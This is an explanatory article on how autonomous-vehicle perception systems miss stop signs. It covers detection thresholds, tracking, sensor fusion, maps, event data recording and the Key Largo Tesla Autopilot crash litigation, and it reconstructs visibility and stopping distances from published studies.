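# Explaining why a self-driving car missed a stop sign or another object

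## How a self-driving car learns of a stop sign, and what explaining a miss means

A self-driving car has software that does some or all of the driving, using data from cameras and other sensors to steer, accelerate and brake. Some of these cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. By August 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had logged 220 million miles with only riders aboard, compared with 380,000 driverless miles for Tesla (Carscoops, 2026). Many more cars have driver-assistance systems, which do part of the driving while a person stays in charge. Both kinds of car sometimes drive past a stop sign or fail to react to a person in the road, and engineers, investigators and courts then want to know why.

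Explaining why a self-driving car missed an object largely means finding where information about that object was lost. The car's perception system consists of the sensors and software that turn raw signals into a description of the car's surroundings. A miss, or false negative, occurs when that description leaves out an object that is in the street. In a conventional system, separately built programs run in sequence to produce the description and act on it, and information about a stop sign can be lost at almost any point in that sequence.

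### From pixels to a track

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, about 13 metres a second. The sign may fill only 10 by 10 pixels of the camera image from 200 metres away, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a complete sign-detection system built at the chipmaker Qualcomm. The sign's width and height in the image double each time the distance halves, so it covers about 20 by 20 pixels at 100 metres, 40 by 40 at 50 and 80 by 80 at 25.

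A neural network, a program that learns from training examples rather than following hand-written rules, searches each image and outputs a list of candidate boxes. Each box is a rectangle with a label, such as "stop sign", and a score between 0 and 1. The score roughly indicates confidence but is not necessarily a probability, so a score of 0.6 need not mean that six in ten such boxes contain a stop sign.

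The software then discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards institute NIST, sets that threshold at 0.20 for stop signs. The researchers ran five detectors side by side, counted any score below 0.20 as zero, and treated the sign as reliably detected only if the average reached 0.75. One weak detector can therefore make a sign fail. Scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.15 average 0.76, but counting the last one as zero lowers the average to 0.73. The researchers chose these numbers for their own test scenario, not as a general safety standard. Lowering any such threshold keeps more real signs but also lets through more phantom ones, and braking suddenly for a phantom sign is dangerous.

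Detectors often draw several boxes around a single sign. A clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. Occasionally it deletes the box around a second sign standing close behind the first. Some newer designs, including the DETR family among the five detectors at NIST, don't use this step.

So far the software has treated each image separately. A tracker links boxes from successive images into a track, the running record of one object. It predicts where each box should appear next, looks for a match nearby, and usually treats boxes without a match in neighbouring images as noise. Stop signs are awkward to track even though they stand still, because common trackers assume steady motion across the image and a sign grows faster in the image as the car approaches. At 30 mph, the sign in the example gains 10 pixels in width during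 the seven and a half seconds between 200 and 100 metres, then 40 pixels in under two seconds between 50 and 25 metres.

Lazar and colleagues measured how many signs are lost to tracking on a deliberately difficult selection of drives. Their detector found 73% of the labelled signs, but only 68% or 69% remained after either of two standard trackers filtered its output. The trackers also removed false alarms, which raised the share of reported signs that were real from 66% to at least 70%. A tracker the team designed to account for the rapid growth of approaching signs raised the share of signs found to 74%.

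The software must then work out which signs apply to the car's own lane, because a stop sign on a side street does not bind traffic on the main road. The Qualcomm rule used the distance from the sign to the nearest lane and whether the sign stood inside the area that the lanes mark out. It wrongly dismissed 11% of the relevant signs. So if an investigator finds no stop sign among the objects that reached the driving decision, the neural network may still have detected one.

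### What each sensor can tell about a sign

Most driverless cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and sensor fusion combines their data into one description of the car's surroundings. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives distance and three-dimensional shape. Radar does something similar with radio waves. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras read street signs, lidar provides precise geometry, and radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain, fog and dust.

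Lidar also helps a car find signs, because manufacturers coat them to reflect light straight back towards its source. The coating makes signs shine in headlights and gives a strong lidar return, so a sign appears in a scan as a bright flat plate beside the road. The review *Deep Learning for Image and Point Cloud Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2020) notes that signs are easy to pick out in lidar data but hard to classify, because the data lack fine texture, whereas signs in camera images are easy to classify. In tests for *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2019), on a Texas university campus, the lidar outlines of stop signs came out as hexagons rather than octagons. Signs more than 100 metres away are even harder to identify, because each returns only a handful of lidar points. Radar cannot read a sign at all, because the metal plate reflects radio waves in much the same way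 whatever is painted on it.

For signs, this weakens the usual argument for carrying several sensors. Waymo (2026), presenting its newest hardware, explained that lidar and radar provide redundancy where a camera's view is limited. That is convincing for a parked lorry, because any of the three sensors can detect that something solid is in the way, and the car needs little more information than that to brake. But a car has to brake for a stop sign because of what the sign means, and it gets that meaning from the camera. Lidar helps the camera find the plate, but only modestly in the Qualcomm tests, where adding it raised average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for how well the boxes match the real signs) from 0.62 to 0.65.

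Lidar can also help to identify false signs in the camera image. Waymo (2021) gave the examples of a stop sign reflected in a shop window and one in an advertisement on the back of a bus. However, Lazar and colleagues found that in an earlier design, a misalignment of less than a degree between the sensors, or a timing error of milliseconds, was enough that the lidar's version of a sign no longer matched the camera's. A fusion rule that requires the two to agree may then reject a sign that the camera read correctly.

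The order of the steps matters here too, and it differs between systems. The final Qualcomm design merges lidar data into the image before the network draws any boxes. Older systems in the 2020 review first looked for signs in the lidar scan, then used the camera to classify them. If something blocked the lidar's view of a sign, the sign never reached the classifier, even if the camera had a clear view of it.

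### Signs that a map can hold, and signs that it cannot

The camera's other backup is a stored map. Waymo maps stop signs, lane markings and kerbs before it starts service in a new area, and its cars use the map alongside their sensors. A good map still gives the software the stop sign's location when a parked van or fog hides the sign. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this backup can fail if the street has changed since it was mapped, or if the car's estimate of its own position drifts, which puts the stored sign in the wrong place.

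The map and the camera are also less independent than they seem. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) combined a sign-recognition network with software that determines each sign's position, to produce map entries from a drive along the road. If a mapmaker works this way and nobody checks the entries, a recognition error during the survey becomes an error in the map used on every later trip.

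Systems differ widely in how much they depend on the map. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the module that handles stop lines uses only lines that mapmakers have linked to a recorded stop sign, according to the documentation page *Stop line*. If the record is missing, the module does nothing, whatever the camera has picked up. Tesla's manual page *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* describes a feature that works mainly from camera images and becomes more accurate with recent map data. In an older edition, Tesla warned owners that even the newest maps lack some stop signs, and that the car may ignore an intersection if something blocks the camera's view of it. A missing map entry might therefore make no difference to a Tesla with a clear view.

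A map can't store the stop sign on a school bus's swing-out arm or the one in a road worker's hand, because their positions change from hour to hour. Whether they apply also changes, since a bus's stop arm means nothing while it is folded away, and a worker's paddle often has STOP on one side and SLOW on the other. The camera has to detect these signs without help from a map, and lidar can at best confirm that there is a plate. Tesla listed temporary stop signs, such as those at construction areas, among the things at which its feature "may or may not stop". Driverless taxis have unlawfully passed school buses with the stop arm out, though such a violation does not by itself show that the camera missed the sign.

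### From the sign to the brakes

Once the sign is in the car's description of the street, the software has to act on it. A prediction stage forecasts what other road users will do, which the car needs at an all-way stop to determine when its turn comes. The planner then chooses the car's path and speed. Autoware's *Stop Line* page describes one simple method, in which the planner takes the stop line from the map, marks a stop point on the path, allowing for the car's length, and sets the speed to zero from there on. The planner lifts this restriction once the car has been stopped for a set time. Control software turns the planned speeds into brake commands.

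To a bystander, a fault in any of these steps can look like a missed sign, but a car can also run a stop sign when every step works as designed. In October 2020 Tesla introduced a "rolling stop" function that took cars through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. It worked only if the driver had enabled it, the software detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and no road into the intersection had a speed limit above 30 mph. A car using the function ran the sign because its software had identified the intersection as an all-way stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, covers 53,822 cars with software that contained the function, and the remedy was to switch it off.

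NHTSA separates detection from response for the same reason. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas running the company's Full Self-Driving software. The investigation covers about 2.9 million cars. In its follow-up letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA describes the aim as assessing whether the software can "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" signals, signs and lane markings.

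Few current systems are as neatly divided as the one in this example. Waymo has replaced many specialised programs with a few large networks, although Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design that still produces an explicit description of objects, their attributes and the road layout before making a driving decision. A separate program then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This check could catch a planner that ignores a known stop sign, but if it relies on the same description of the street, it cannot catch a sign missing from that description. An end-to-end model, one trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path, has no separately built stages to search for the cause of a miss.

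### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The consequences of a miss depend on who is supposed to be driving. The standard scale, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). According to NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a Level 2 system steers and controls speed continuously while the driver remains fully responsible. A Level 3 system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system is fully responsible for driving within a limited service area and needs no human driver. Driverless taxis operate at Level 4. NHTSA tells American buyers that every car on sale needs the driver's full attention at all times.

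SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns the level to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car. The level also depends on the roles that the designers intended, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. The same miss can therefore be trivial at one level and grave at another. Carlton and Eshete (2023) note in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* that at low levels of automation, sign recognition may do no more than show the sign on the dashboard. In that case, a miss only means that the icon doesn't appear. At Level 2, the car may fail to slow down, and the driver has to notice and brake. At Level 4, there may be no one in the car to notice, and although a person elsewhere may offer advice (remote assistance), the software has to stop the car.

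An attentive driver who brakes for a stop sign that the software missed prevents the violation and may never realise that the software missed it. Waymo similarly argues for driverless experience on the grounds that human supervisors can unconsciously compensate in situations that the software would have handled badly alone. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but the effect is real enough to make violation counts a poor guide to how often a driver-assistance system misses signs.

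### Four questions in one

"Why did it miss the sign?" combines four questions: what happened, which component failed, why that component failed, and who is responsible. Each requires different evidence, and people who argue about an incident are often answering different questions.

In an invented example, a driverless taxi crosses an intersection at 25 mph on a clear afternoon without stopping. Its log shows a box around the stop sign from 70 metres onwards, with a score that flickers between 0.45 and 0.55 as a tree's shadow moves over the sign. Because the threshold is 0.50, the box appears and disappears, no track forms, and the planner never receives a stop sign. A good log can establish what happened almost completely.

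It is harder to say which component failed, because a lower threshold, a tracker that was slower to drop boxes, or an entry in the map would each have stopped the taxi. Choosing among them requires some prior idea of what each part was supposed to do. There may be no single faulty component. McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021) observe in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* that a module can be reasonable given what its supplier knows and still create danger in combination with another equally reasonable module. A detector whose boxes flicker in dappled shade and a tracker that drops flickering boxes would be such a pair.

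If the engineers conclude that the detector caused the miss, they still have to explain why its scores were so low. Perhaps the training images included few signs in patchy shade, or the network had come to rely on an even red surface. The engineers can't find the reason in the log alone, because it records what the network did that afternoon and not what it learned in training.

Law and contract determine who is answerable for a miss. McLachlan and colleagues describe two bodies of rules that developed alongside the motor car, one for manufacturers and one for drivers. For example, a brake manufacturer must meet technical standards, while the driver must brake at the right moment. Without a driver, some duties have no obvious owner. Their example is the duty to make sure children wear seat belts, which might pass to the car's software or to an adult passenger. In the invented case, the engineers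 could establish exactly why the score dipped to 0.45 and still not know whether the detector's supplier, the mapping team or the taxi company was responsible for making sure the car stopped.

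## Securing and reading the vehicle's record

Without the taxi's saved scores, the engineers in the taxi example would not have known that the sign's score had flickered around 0.50. Many cars save less data, and may not keep it for long. An investigator therefore starts by finding out which data still exist, who holds them and what might overwrite them.

### What the record needs to contain

Each stage of the software produces its own kind of data. If the taxi had saved only finished tracks, the investigator would learn that no stop sign had reached the planner, but not which earlier step had lost it. Saved detections would narrow this down, provided they include the boxes that fell below the threshold. Otherwise, a sign that scored 0.45 would not appear in the log.

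The planned paths show whether the software ever planned to stop the car. Raw sensor data (camera images, lidar points and radar returns) show what information the car received. Engineers can use them for counterfactual replay, rerunning the event with one thing changed. A faithful rerun also needs the software and map versions that the car was using that day. Companies often update both remotely, and if a newer network detects the sign in a rerun, that proves little about the older one.

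The clocks that timestamp the vehicle's records also have to agree. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second, so if the camera's clock and the brake controller's clock differ by a tenth of a second, the investigator will misplace the car by 9 feet. Remote assistance adds another clock, because the company's servers record one end of the exchange. If a remote worker told a taxi that a junction was clear, the investigator needs to know whether the message arrived before or after the taxi decided to go.

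No car keeps all of this for long. Eight cameras, each taking 36 images a second at 1.2 megapixels and 12 bits per pixel, produce about half a gigabyte every second, or nearly two terabytes an hour. Cars usually hold the data in a rolling buffer, where new data continually replace the oldest. An event such as an airbag deployment makes the car save a copy of the buffer. A car that runs a stop sign and hits nothing may never save a copy, so the images may be gone by the time a witness complains.

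### What the rules require

The ordinary crash recorder, or event data recorder, predates automated driving. It can show that a car never slowed for a stop sign, but not whether the car's software detected the sign. The US standard, Part 563 of the federal vehicle safety rules, doesn't require manufacturers to install a recorder, but it specifies what one must store if they do. The main items are seat-belt and airbag data, along with speed, throttle position and whether the brake was on, recorded twice a second for the five seconds before a crash. At 62 mph, a car travels 45 feet between readings. In December 2024 NHTSA extended the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, with a main compliance date of September 2027. The European Union has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024.

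UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, requires a different device in cars with Level 3 automated lane-keeping. This "data storage system for automated driving" records when the system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. It is meant to establish whether the person or the system was driving. It does not store what the system detected, and its timestamps need only be accurate to within a second.

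California's Vehicle Code is more useful for investigating a missed sign. A company that deploys autonomous cars there must equip them to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a read-only format, and must keep the data for three years. But this requirement also applies only if there is a collision, and it doesn't cover the software's scores and tracks.

Neither the UN rule nor the California rule covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems. For these systems, the availability of any data beyond speed and braking depends on what the manufacturer chose to save and can still find. A 2019 crash in Florida led to the fullest public account of what can happen to that data.

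### The crash at Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. According to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* (2025), the car went through flashing lights and a stop sign at a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had stopped there to look at the stars. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

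The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Teslas of that generation produced a "collision snapshot" after a crash. The car's computer gathered the relevant data into one package, compressed it and sent it wirelessly to Tesla. Tesla's servers unpacked it and indexed it under two identifiers, one for the Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla can use such a package to make an "augmented video", which shows the software's detections and planned path over the camera footage.

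The car sent its snapshot moments after the crash, according to court records described in Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, which marked it for deletion. Unlinking a file frees its space for reuse, but the contents stay on the chip until the computer overwrites them. The car's copy survived in that state for the next five years.

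The snapshot was nearly lost about two months after the crash, when Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took the Autopilot computer and the separate unit that runs the centre screen to a Tesla service centre. A technician downloaded what he could and told Riso that the data were corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Powering it on was risky because start-up can trigger software updates, which may overwrite unlinked files. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reports that the technician usually worked on damaged batteries and had no training in forensic data recovery. Riso received phone and screen data and one forward-facing video, and closed his investigation without the snapshot.

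Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and asked for the crash data in 2023. Tesla searched its servers under both identifiers, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two units from the Highway Patrol. That October, a Tesla specialist known online as greentheonly examined a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's memory, so he never had to start the computer itself. Within minutes he found the unlinked data and the entry confirming that Tesla had received the snapshot, which proved that a second copy had existed.

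It is less clear what happened to the second copy. Tesla told the court that it had held the data all along and had failed to find them. But David Shoemaker, who managed an Autopilot team at Tesla, testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the snapshot, most likely along with a large batch of other files. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberate concealment. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intended to withhold or destroy anything. She attributed the delay to negligence, declined to enter judgment against Tesla over it, and ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data.

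A future investigator may not be able to repeat the recovery. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not extract the data from a car that crashed today.

### What the snapshot showed

The car had detected the stop sign, the stop bar painted on the road, the road's edge, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. In its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida lists these detections among the facts not materially in dispute. The car gave no audible warning of anything it had detected, and its emergency brakes never engaged.

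The augmented video also gives distances, which the table converts to times because they are easier to judge, assuming a steady 62 mph. The table adds two figures from outside the video: McGee's estimate of how far away a driver watching the road could have seen the junction, and the plaintiffs' claim that the car's radar detected the Tahoe from over 350 feet.

| Event | Distance ahead | Time left at 62 mph |
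|---|---|---|
| Junction in clear view of an attentive driver | at least 1,000 ft | 11 s |
| Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | over 350 ft | 3.8 s |
| Video marks a vehicle | about 170 ft | 1.9 s |
| Autopilot aborts, with a visual alert | about 150 ft | 1.65 s |
| Video marks a pedestrian | about 116 ft | 1.3 s |

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the video showed McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. He was right, but the main evidence for this is the long, clear view of the junction, which could be established without the snapshot. Less than two seconds remained after the first frame that marks the Tahoe.

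The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, used the same video to argue that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. This argument fits the detections well. It is less clear whether a warning would have prevented the crash, because a warning at 170 feet would have given McGee, whose head was down, 1.9 seconds to look up, understand what he saw and brake. The radar claim is important to the plaintiffs' argument because, if correct, it would double that time. It came from ordinary log data, which Tesla had also been late to produce, not from the snapshot. But a radar return from a stationary object is weaker evidence than a labelled box, because bridges and roadside signs also produce such returns.

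Some of the record cannot be interpreted. The video shows the car planning a path through the Tahoe, and Kushner describes the projected path lurching as the car approached. This suggests that the software could not find a good route, but the car logged no reason for aborting.

The parties also disagreed about the warnings, despite precise timestamps. The log shows that the car alerted McGee 66.1 seconds before the crash that cruise control would not brake. The plaintiffs said he received no further alerts, although both sides accepted that a visual alert accompanied the abort. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) counted one audible and four visual warnings in the final 75 seconds. The counts may differ partly because Tesla's window began about nine seconds earlier, so neither count means much without the window it covers.

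### A sign the car detected and was not built to obey

The car ran the stop sign because Autopilot in 2019 had no function for stopping at stop signs and the driver, McGee, was pressing the accelerator, not because the software failed to see the sign. Pressing the accelerator had taken the car above Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. McGee testified that he knew Autopilot couldn't stop at stop signs and that stopping was his job. According to Tesla, even the plaintiffs' expert accepted that no Level 2 car of that year could have stopped at the sign by itself.

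The Tahoe is a more difficult case because the car had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could both operate at up to 90 mph. Tesla said these features covered only vehicles directly ahead in the car's own lane, seen from behind, and that braking for objects outside the lane would cause dangerous stops for phantom hazards. It said the car had detected the Tahoe in a "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and could not brake or steer.

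If that is right, the augmented video may not show what the car was acting on. A box around the Tahoe shows that some program in the car had detected it, but that program may have had no connection to the brakes. An investigator needs design documents or source code to tell which outputs could affect the driving, and in this case Tesla held both. The account of shadow mode comes from Tesla's own motion to overturn the verdict.

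The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should not have been available on that road at all, so they did not need to prove that it should have obeyed the sign. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Tesla's instructions restricted Autopilot to divided, limited-access highways without stop signs or crossing traffic. The software did not enforce this restriction. The plaintiffs also said that the car did too little to keep McGee's attention on the road, and that it should have warned him or braked for the Tahoe.

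Their argument about attention relied on three months of the car's logs, a much longer record than the snapshot. The logs showed 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut itself off for the rest of a drive because McGee had ignored its warnings. He could reset it by shifting into park and back into drive, and on average he had it running again in two and a half minutes. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, concluded that a one-week suspension would have prevented the crash. Tesla objected that a suspension would also have changed the timing of every later strikeout, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that night. Bloom called that argument persuasive but left the jury to decide how much weight Moore's opinion deserved.

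### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who had settled separately, 67%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. The percentages divide legal responsibility but don't show which alleged defects persuaded the jurors.

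The missing data may also have influenced the jury. Tesla complained in its post-trial motion that the plaintiffs had called three witnesses solely to testify about its handling of the data, which they presented as a cover-up. Bloom had ruled the data evidence irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed Tesla knew its car was defective. Tesla pointed out that one of the plaintiffs' experts had told the press she thought the jury awarded punitive damages because of the cover-up. Tesla has an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible. It suggests that careless record-keeping can cost a company more in damages than the contents of the records would have.

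Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the attorneys general of those three states backed Tesla and asked the court at least to reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and of the driver being misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The case was still before the court on 9 November, when Curley reported Tesla's latest argument that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (*Tesla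 Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

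## Working out whether the object could have been seen in time

At Key Largo, a driver watching the road could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, so nobody had to ask whether the stop sign came into view too late. In many other cases, an investigator has to answer that question first. If a van hid the sign until a car doing 30 mph was 15 metres away, the miss needs a different explanation than if the sign was in plain view for ten seconds. The investigator works out how far away the car was when its sensors could first make out the object, and compares that with the distance the car needed to stop.

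### Sight lines, size and light

The reconstruction starts with a scale plan of the street, showing the car's position at each moment (taken from its log), the location and height of each sensor, and anything that stood between the sensors and the sign. Lidar data, if the car saved them, show the outlines of parked vehicles that left before anyone measured the street.

Suppose a stop sign stands 4 metres to the right of the camera's path, and a tall van stands at the kerb with its closer side 2 metres to the right of that path. A straight line from the camera to the sign enters the van's strip of road at the line's midpoint, so the line is clear only once that midpoint is beyond the van's front bumper. If the bumper is 10 metres short of the sign, the sign comes into view when the car is 20 metres away. If the van stands 5 metres further back from the sign, the sign comes into view at 30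 metres.

The investigator can work out how much of the sign was in view at each distance by drawing lines from the sensor to many points on the sign's face. Each sensor needs its own check, because a lidar on the roof may have a clear view over a parked car that blocks a camera behind the windscreen. But even a roof lidar can be too low. Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, calculated that a lidar mounted a foot above the roof of an average saloon car is 68 inches off the ground, too low to see over an average light pickup truck at 76 inches.

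The date, time and place determine the sun's position, which shows whether the camera faced into glare. Weather stations record rain and fog. Any saved camera images are better evidence than either.

Before blaming a miss on bad weather, the investigator should check how often the software usually misses signs in such weather. Lazar and colleagues measured misses over more than 2,500 hours of driving and found that the Qualcomm software missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day. It missed 0.52% in clear weather, 0.72% in fog and 0.27% in heavy snow. They attribute the lower rates at night and in snow to signs shining in headlights and to cars going more slowly in snow, which gives the software more images of each sign. Part of the night-time advantage may not be real, because the people checking the results also had trouble making out distant signs in the dark, and a sign that nobody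 labelled can't count as missed.

### How much road the car needed

A car covers some distance before it begins to brake and some more while braking. Vassilev and colleagues at NIST add the two:

stopping distance = (s × r ÷ 3.6) + (s² ÷ (250 × f))

Here s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r is the reaction time in seconds, and f is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. Dividing by 3.6 converts the speed to metres per second. The 250 is a rounded constant that combines gravitational acceleration with the unit conversion.

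At 30 mph (48.29 km/h) with a one-second reaction, the formula gives a stopping distance of 25.84 metres on dry asphalt, where f is 0.75, and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt, where f is 0.25. The table splits these distances into reaction and braking, and adds figures for a faster car. It also shows how wide a sign would be in the image at each stopping distance. The widths assume a camera like Qualcomm's, in which a sign 200 metres away is 10 pixels wide.

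| Speed and road | Before braking | While braking | Total | Width of sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph, dry | 13.4 m | 12.4 m | 25.8 m | 77 pixels |
| 30 mph, wet | 13.4 m | 37.3 m | 50.7 m | 39 pixels |
| 60 mph, dry | 26.8 m | 49.7 m | 76.5 m | 26 pixels |

At 30 mph, then, a sign's small size in the image rarely justifies a late detection, though it might at 60 mph. Lazar and colleagues' detector had an average precision of 0.80 on signs between 32 and 96 pixels across, but only 0.51 on smaller ones.

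The formula's result depends on the reaction time and friction values used. Vassilev and colleagues cite human reaction times of 0.5 to 2 seconds, which would put the dry-road distance at 30 mph between 19 and 39 metres. For automated cars in California, they cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds. Their wet-road friction value is near the low end of the 0.1 to 0.6 range they give for wet or icy asphalt. Raising f to 0.5 reduces the wet-road distance to 32 metres. An investigator should therefore take the reaction time from the car's log and measure the friction on the street itself.

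In the example with the van, a car with a one-second reaction time can't stop in time for a sign that comes into view at 20 metres, even on a dry road. If the sign comes into view at 30 metres, the car can stop in time on a dry road but not on a wet one.

### Five detectors and a parked ambulance

A network may not recognise a sign that is in view, so the investigator also needs to know how well detectors recognise a partly visible sign. Vassilev and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car approached a stop sign at a constant 30 mph while five detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR) processed its camera images. To pass, their average score had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, then stay at least that high. That distance is slightly shorter than the one the formula gives.

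The first set of tests combined three settings each for cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and the sun's direction with four levels of occlusion, from none to high, making 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more extreme weather and more obstacles, including trees, bushes, poles and a pedestrian. It also included signs with an altered appearance, which produced erratic scores even in clear weather.

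Many scenarios passed. In clear weather with nothing in the way, the average score rose steadily and crossed 0.75 well before the car reached the stopping distance. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun hurt performance most. The table shows some of the failures the team examined in detail.

| Simulated conditions | Average score at 25.55 m | Where it passed 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance partly hiding the sign, clear day | about 0 | 13.55 m |
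| Same ambulance, rainy night | about 0 | about 12.55 m |
| Same ambulance, rainy day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Same ambulance, night with rain and fog | about 0 | 11–12 m |
| Tree partly hiding the sign, heavy rain and fog, low sun | 0.70 | briefly at 19.55 m, steadily from about 8 m |

On the clear day, a car that began to react 13.55 metres from the sign would travel 13.4 metres before its brakes came on, so it would reach the sign at almost 30 mph. Rain, fog and darkness delayed recognition by only another metre or two. In these examples the ambulance caused most of the delay, so an investigator who blamed the weather would be wrong.

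In some runs the score rose and then fell as the car got closer. On the rainy night it reached 0.68 at 16.55 metres, dropped to 0.55 at 13.55 metres, and then recovered. This is dangerous because a planner might start braking for the sign and then stop. Software that keeps tracking an object while it is briefly hidden could also keep tracking the sign through some of these dips, but the tests scored each image separately.

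The team saw a similar dip on a real road. A human driver approached a stop sign at 10 mph while a person stood partly in front of it. The average score passed 0.75 at about 28 metres and stayed high until about 12 metres. It fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. Vassilev and colleagues treat this as instability in the detectors. But the person may simply have covered more of the sign at 10 metres than at 12, because the line from the camera to the sign shifts as the car moves. The study doesn't measure how much of the sign was visible at each distance, which would distinguish the two explanations.

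In the other road test, at 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 metres. The average score was zero and the detectors agreed almost perfectly, so there was none of the wide disagreement that had warned of trouble elsewhere in the study. The score passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. A car that took one second to react from there would still be doing about 22 mph at the sign.

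Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. All five detectors were trained on the same general collection of photographs, so they may miss the same objects. The 0.20 cut-off also exaggerates agreement, because five detectors that each scored the sign at 0.19 would all count as detecting nothing.

The study is a poor guide to how often a driverless taxi would miss a sign. The detectors were general-purpose models rather than a manufacturer's own. They used only camera images and had no map, although the test car also carried lidar and radar. The simulator simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur, and the study included only two road tests. Vassilev and colleagues chose the detailed cases to illustrate failures and give no overall pass rate.

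The study also used the dry-road stopping distance for the rainy scenarios, so a pass in the rain is less reassuring. With the friction from the study's own wet-road example, a car that recognised the sign at 25.55 metres would still be doing about 25 mph when it reached the sign. The study does give an investigator a list of combinations worth checking. Safety engineers call these triggering conditions, meaning circumstances that expose a weakness in a system that is working as built.

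### Deciding which misses to excuse

In the ambulance scenario, the detectors recognised the sign late, but part of it was hidden, so the delay may not be the software's fault. Lazar and colleagues propose labelling each sign as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% hidden. Engineers could then separate software errors from cases in which detection was physically impossible, and exclude those cases from the detector's score. This is sensible, though limited, because without such a filter a team could spend weeks looking for a fault in the network when the sign could not have been detected.

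But the score then depends heavily on how hidden a sign must be before the team excludes it. Suppose a detector misses 50 of 1,000 signs, a miss rate of 5%. It misses 9 of the 900 signs in full view, 15 of the 60 that are half hidden, and 26 of the 40 that are three-quarters hidden. Excluding the three-quarters-hidden signs halves the miss rate to 2.5%. Excluding the half-hidden signs as well lowers it to 1%.

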